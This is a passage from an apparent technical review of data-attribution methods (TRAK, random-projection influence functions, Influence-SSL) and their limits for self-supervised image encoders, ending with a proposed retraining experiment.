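In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) examine the steps that make TRAK computationally practical. They compare its scores with the true effect of leaving out one example in two extreme cases: the query is the training example itself, or it is independent of the training data. In theory, the true influence in the first case is larger by a factor of about $\|\beta^\star\|$, the length of the true parameter vector.

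The Newton step adds a negligible error. Linearisation adds an error as large as the influence itself, but it mostly preserves the gap between the two cases. Projecting $d$ parameters down to $k$ numbers is more damaging because it shrinks the large influences more than the small ones, multiplying them by factors of order $k/d$ and $\sqrt{k/d}$ respectively. If $\|\beta^\star\|=10$ and $k/d=0.01$, a tenfold gap disappears, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

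The table shows this in a simulation with three classes and 200 parameters. It reports the 5th percentile of influence sizes for identical pairs divided by the 95th percentile for independent pairs, so a value above 1 means the two groups hardly overlap.

| Influence | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True | 1.66 |
| Linearised | 1.49 |
| Linearised, with the Newton step | 1.49 |
| Projected to 75% of the parameters | 1.42 |
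| Projected to 50% | 1.11 |
| Projected to 25% | 0.89 |
| Projected to 10% | 0.42 |

Tong and colleagues conclude that TRAK can separate very influential examples from unimportant ones if the projection is large enough, but that its exact ranking may differ significantly from the true ranking. Mukherjee and colleagues summarise the paper more favourably, citing it for the claim that TRAK's approximations largely preserve influence scores and their ranking. Tong and colleagues' main theorems require fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most image encoders.

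*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual justification for projection isn't enough. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that a random projection approximately preserves lengths and inner products, but influence has the form $g^\top F^{-1}g'$, where $g$ and $g'$ are gradients and $F$ is a curvature matrix. If the largest eigenvalue of $F$ is 1 and another is 0.001, an error of 0.001 barely changes the first but can double the second, which would halve every influence along the second eigenvector.

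Without regularisation, they prove, a projection preserves all influences between gradients in the range of $F$ only if it has at least as many dimensions as the rank of $F$. For a large network, this is typically about the number of training examples. Adding $\lambda I$ to $F$ before inverting it relaxes the requirement. The necessary size then depends on the effective dimension,

$$d_\lambda=\sum_j\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\lambda},$$

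where $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of $F$. With 100 eigenvalues of 1, 4,900 of 0.0001 and $\lambda=0.01$, the rank is 5,000 but the effective dimension is only about 148. In their experiments, a projection 10 to 100 times the effective dimension was sufficient, which in this example would be anywhere from about 1,500 to 15,000 dimensions.

Strong regularisation brings the projected scores closer to the unprojected ones, but it also discards curvature information that helps predict the results of retraining. The best linear datamodelling scores came at intermediate values of $\lambda$. Hu and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda$ by that score first, then increasing the projection dimension. Their theorems compare projected with unprojected influence, so they don't establish how well either matches the effect of leaving an example out. CAIRN's sketch avoids the problem with the inverse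 because its similarity is a plain inner product, so it also doesn't discount redundant examples.

### When an example has no loss term of its own

The usual influence function is derived for a training loss that is a sum with one term per example, so removing an example means setting the weight of its term to zero. Most self-supervised losses don't have this form.

In SimCLR, each image in a batch of 256 is the anchor in two loss terms, and its views appear as negatives in the other 510. Suppose a view's exponentiated similarities are 6 for its partner and 3 and 1 for two negatives. The loss is $-\log0.6=0.51$, and removing the first negative lowers it to $-\log(6/7)=0.15$. Deleting only the two terms in which an image is the anchor would miss this effect. CLIP's loss has the same structure, and TRAK gives each pair a score that doesn't separate out the pair's role as a negative for others.

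The Barlow Twins loss has no terms for single images, because it depends on correlations over the whole batch. With one coordinate, the simplified loss is $(1-C)^2$. Suppose the products of the two views' embeddings are 2, 1, 1 and 0 for four images. Their average $C$ is 1, so the loss is zero. With the embeddings held fixed, leaving out either the first or the last image raises the loss to 0.11, but leaving out both keeps it at zero. The effects of removal therefore aren't additive, although the linear datamodelling score predicts outputs by adding attribution scores.

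VICReg's invariance term separates by image, but its variance and covariance terms do not. BYOL's formula has a separate term for each image.

Deng, Tang and Ma (2024), in *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss*, define removal for losses that need not be a sum of per-example terms. They write the loss as $\mathcal L(\theta,b)$, where $b_i$ is 1 if example $i$ is present and 0 if it is removed. The effect of removing example $i$ is the difference between the minimisers with $b_i=0$ and $b_i=1$. Because $b_i$ can't take values in between, they replace the usual derivative with a finite difference. Their estimates closely matched retraining for a survival model, node embeddings of a network and a ranking model, and were up to 1,000 times faster to compute. The node embeddings used a contrastive loss, but none of the three models was an image encoder.

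Retraining avoids the problem, because you can leave an image out of the dataset with any loss function, and only predicting the result is difficult.

### Influence-SSL and its retraining test

Harilal, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *Where Did Your Model Learn That?*, propose an influence function for encoders trained without labels, called Influence-SSL. For an image $x$, they add random noise to get $\hat x$ and measure the cosine distance $\ell(x)$ between the two embeddings. The score is

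$$I(x)=-\nabla_\theta\ell(x)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(x),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the model's loss over the dataset. Images with scores of large magnitude count as influential. Both gradients come from the same image, so the score estimates an image's influence on the stability of its own embedding. It can't tell which training images affected a given query, an extension that Harilal and colleagues leave to future work.

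The derivation treats the training loss as a sum over images, which isn't true of SimCLR or Barlow Twins, two of the three objectives Harilal and colleagues tested (the third was BYOL). Cosine distance also leaves out an image's role as a negative for other images. In their analysis of a linear network, they use the Hessian of one image's loss, and the score equals minus twice that loss. Ranking images by score is then the same as ranking them by how far the perturbation moves their embeddings. This measures sensitivity, and may be a poor guide to what would happen if an image were absent from training.

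The scores are at least reproducible. With ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, scores from two training runs had a correlation above 0.96 for all three objectives. Replacing the noise with random crops gave a correlation of 0.95 with the original scores, but combinations of flips, blurring and colour changes gave only 0.72 to 0.74.

On CIFAR-100, the most influential images mostly had plain white or black backgrounds, and the least influential included many duplicates. The five lowest-scoring automobiles in CIFAR-10 were all copies of the same car with BYOL, compared with two duplicates with SimCLR and one with Barlow Twins. SimCLR thus falls between the two non-contrastive objectives, though five images from one class are very little evidence. On FairFace, with BYOL, the influential images tended to show faces turned sideways or in poor light, and Black and Middle Eastern faces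 were overrepresented among the top 100.

Harilal and colleagues removed the highest-scoring images from the training set, retrained SimCLR, BYOL and Barlow Twins for 250 epochs with three random seeds, and measured classification accuracy. Accuracy rose for all three, whereas removing influential images from a supervised model's training set lowered its accuracy. Removing low-scoring images made all the models worse. Harilal and colleagues suggest that images with plain backgrounds connect unrelated classes in the embedding space, so removing them helps.

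This test covers two non-contrastive objectives and shows that the score identifies images whose removal affects the encoder. However, overall accuracy doesn't measure how any particular embedding moved. The experiments with KREPES, CAIRN and Influence-SSL therefore don't establish that the images ranked highest for a query caused its embedding in a non-contrastive encoder.

A direct test would adapt the CLIP experiment by removing each query's top landmarks from the pretraining data, retraining with several seeds and measuring how the query's cosine similarity to fixed reference images changes. Removing the same number of nearest neighbours would provide the baseline. Ten landmarks would probably be too few, since they make up only 0.02% of CIFAR-10's training set and differences between random seeds could easily hide the effect of removing them.

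It would take less compute to remove a random half of the landmarks in each run and keep all the other images, because the same retrained encoders could then be used for every query. With 2,000 landmarks, each run would omit 2% of the training set. Since KREPES's influence scores don't include direction, one would have to add the landmarks' contributions as vectors, compute the change in cosine similarity that the surrogate predicts, and correlate it with the change after retraining.
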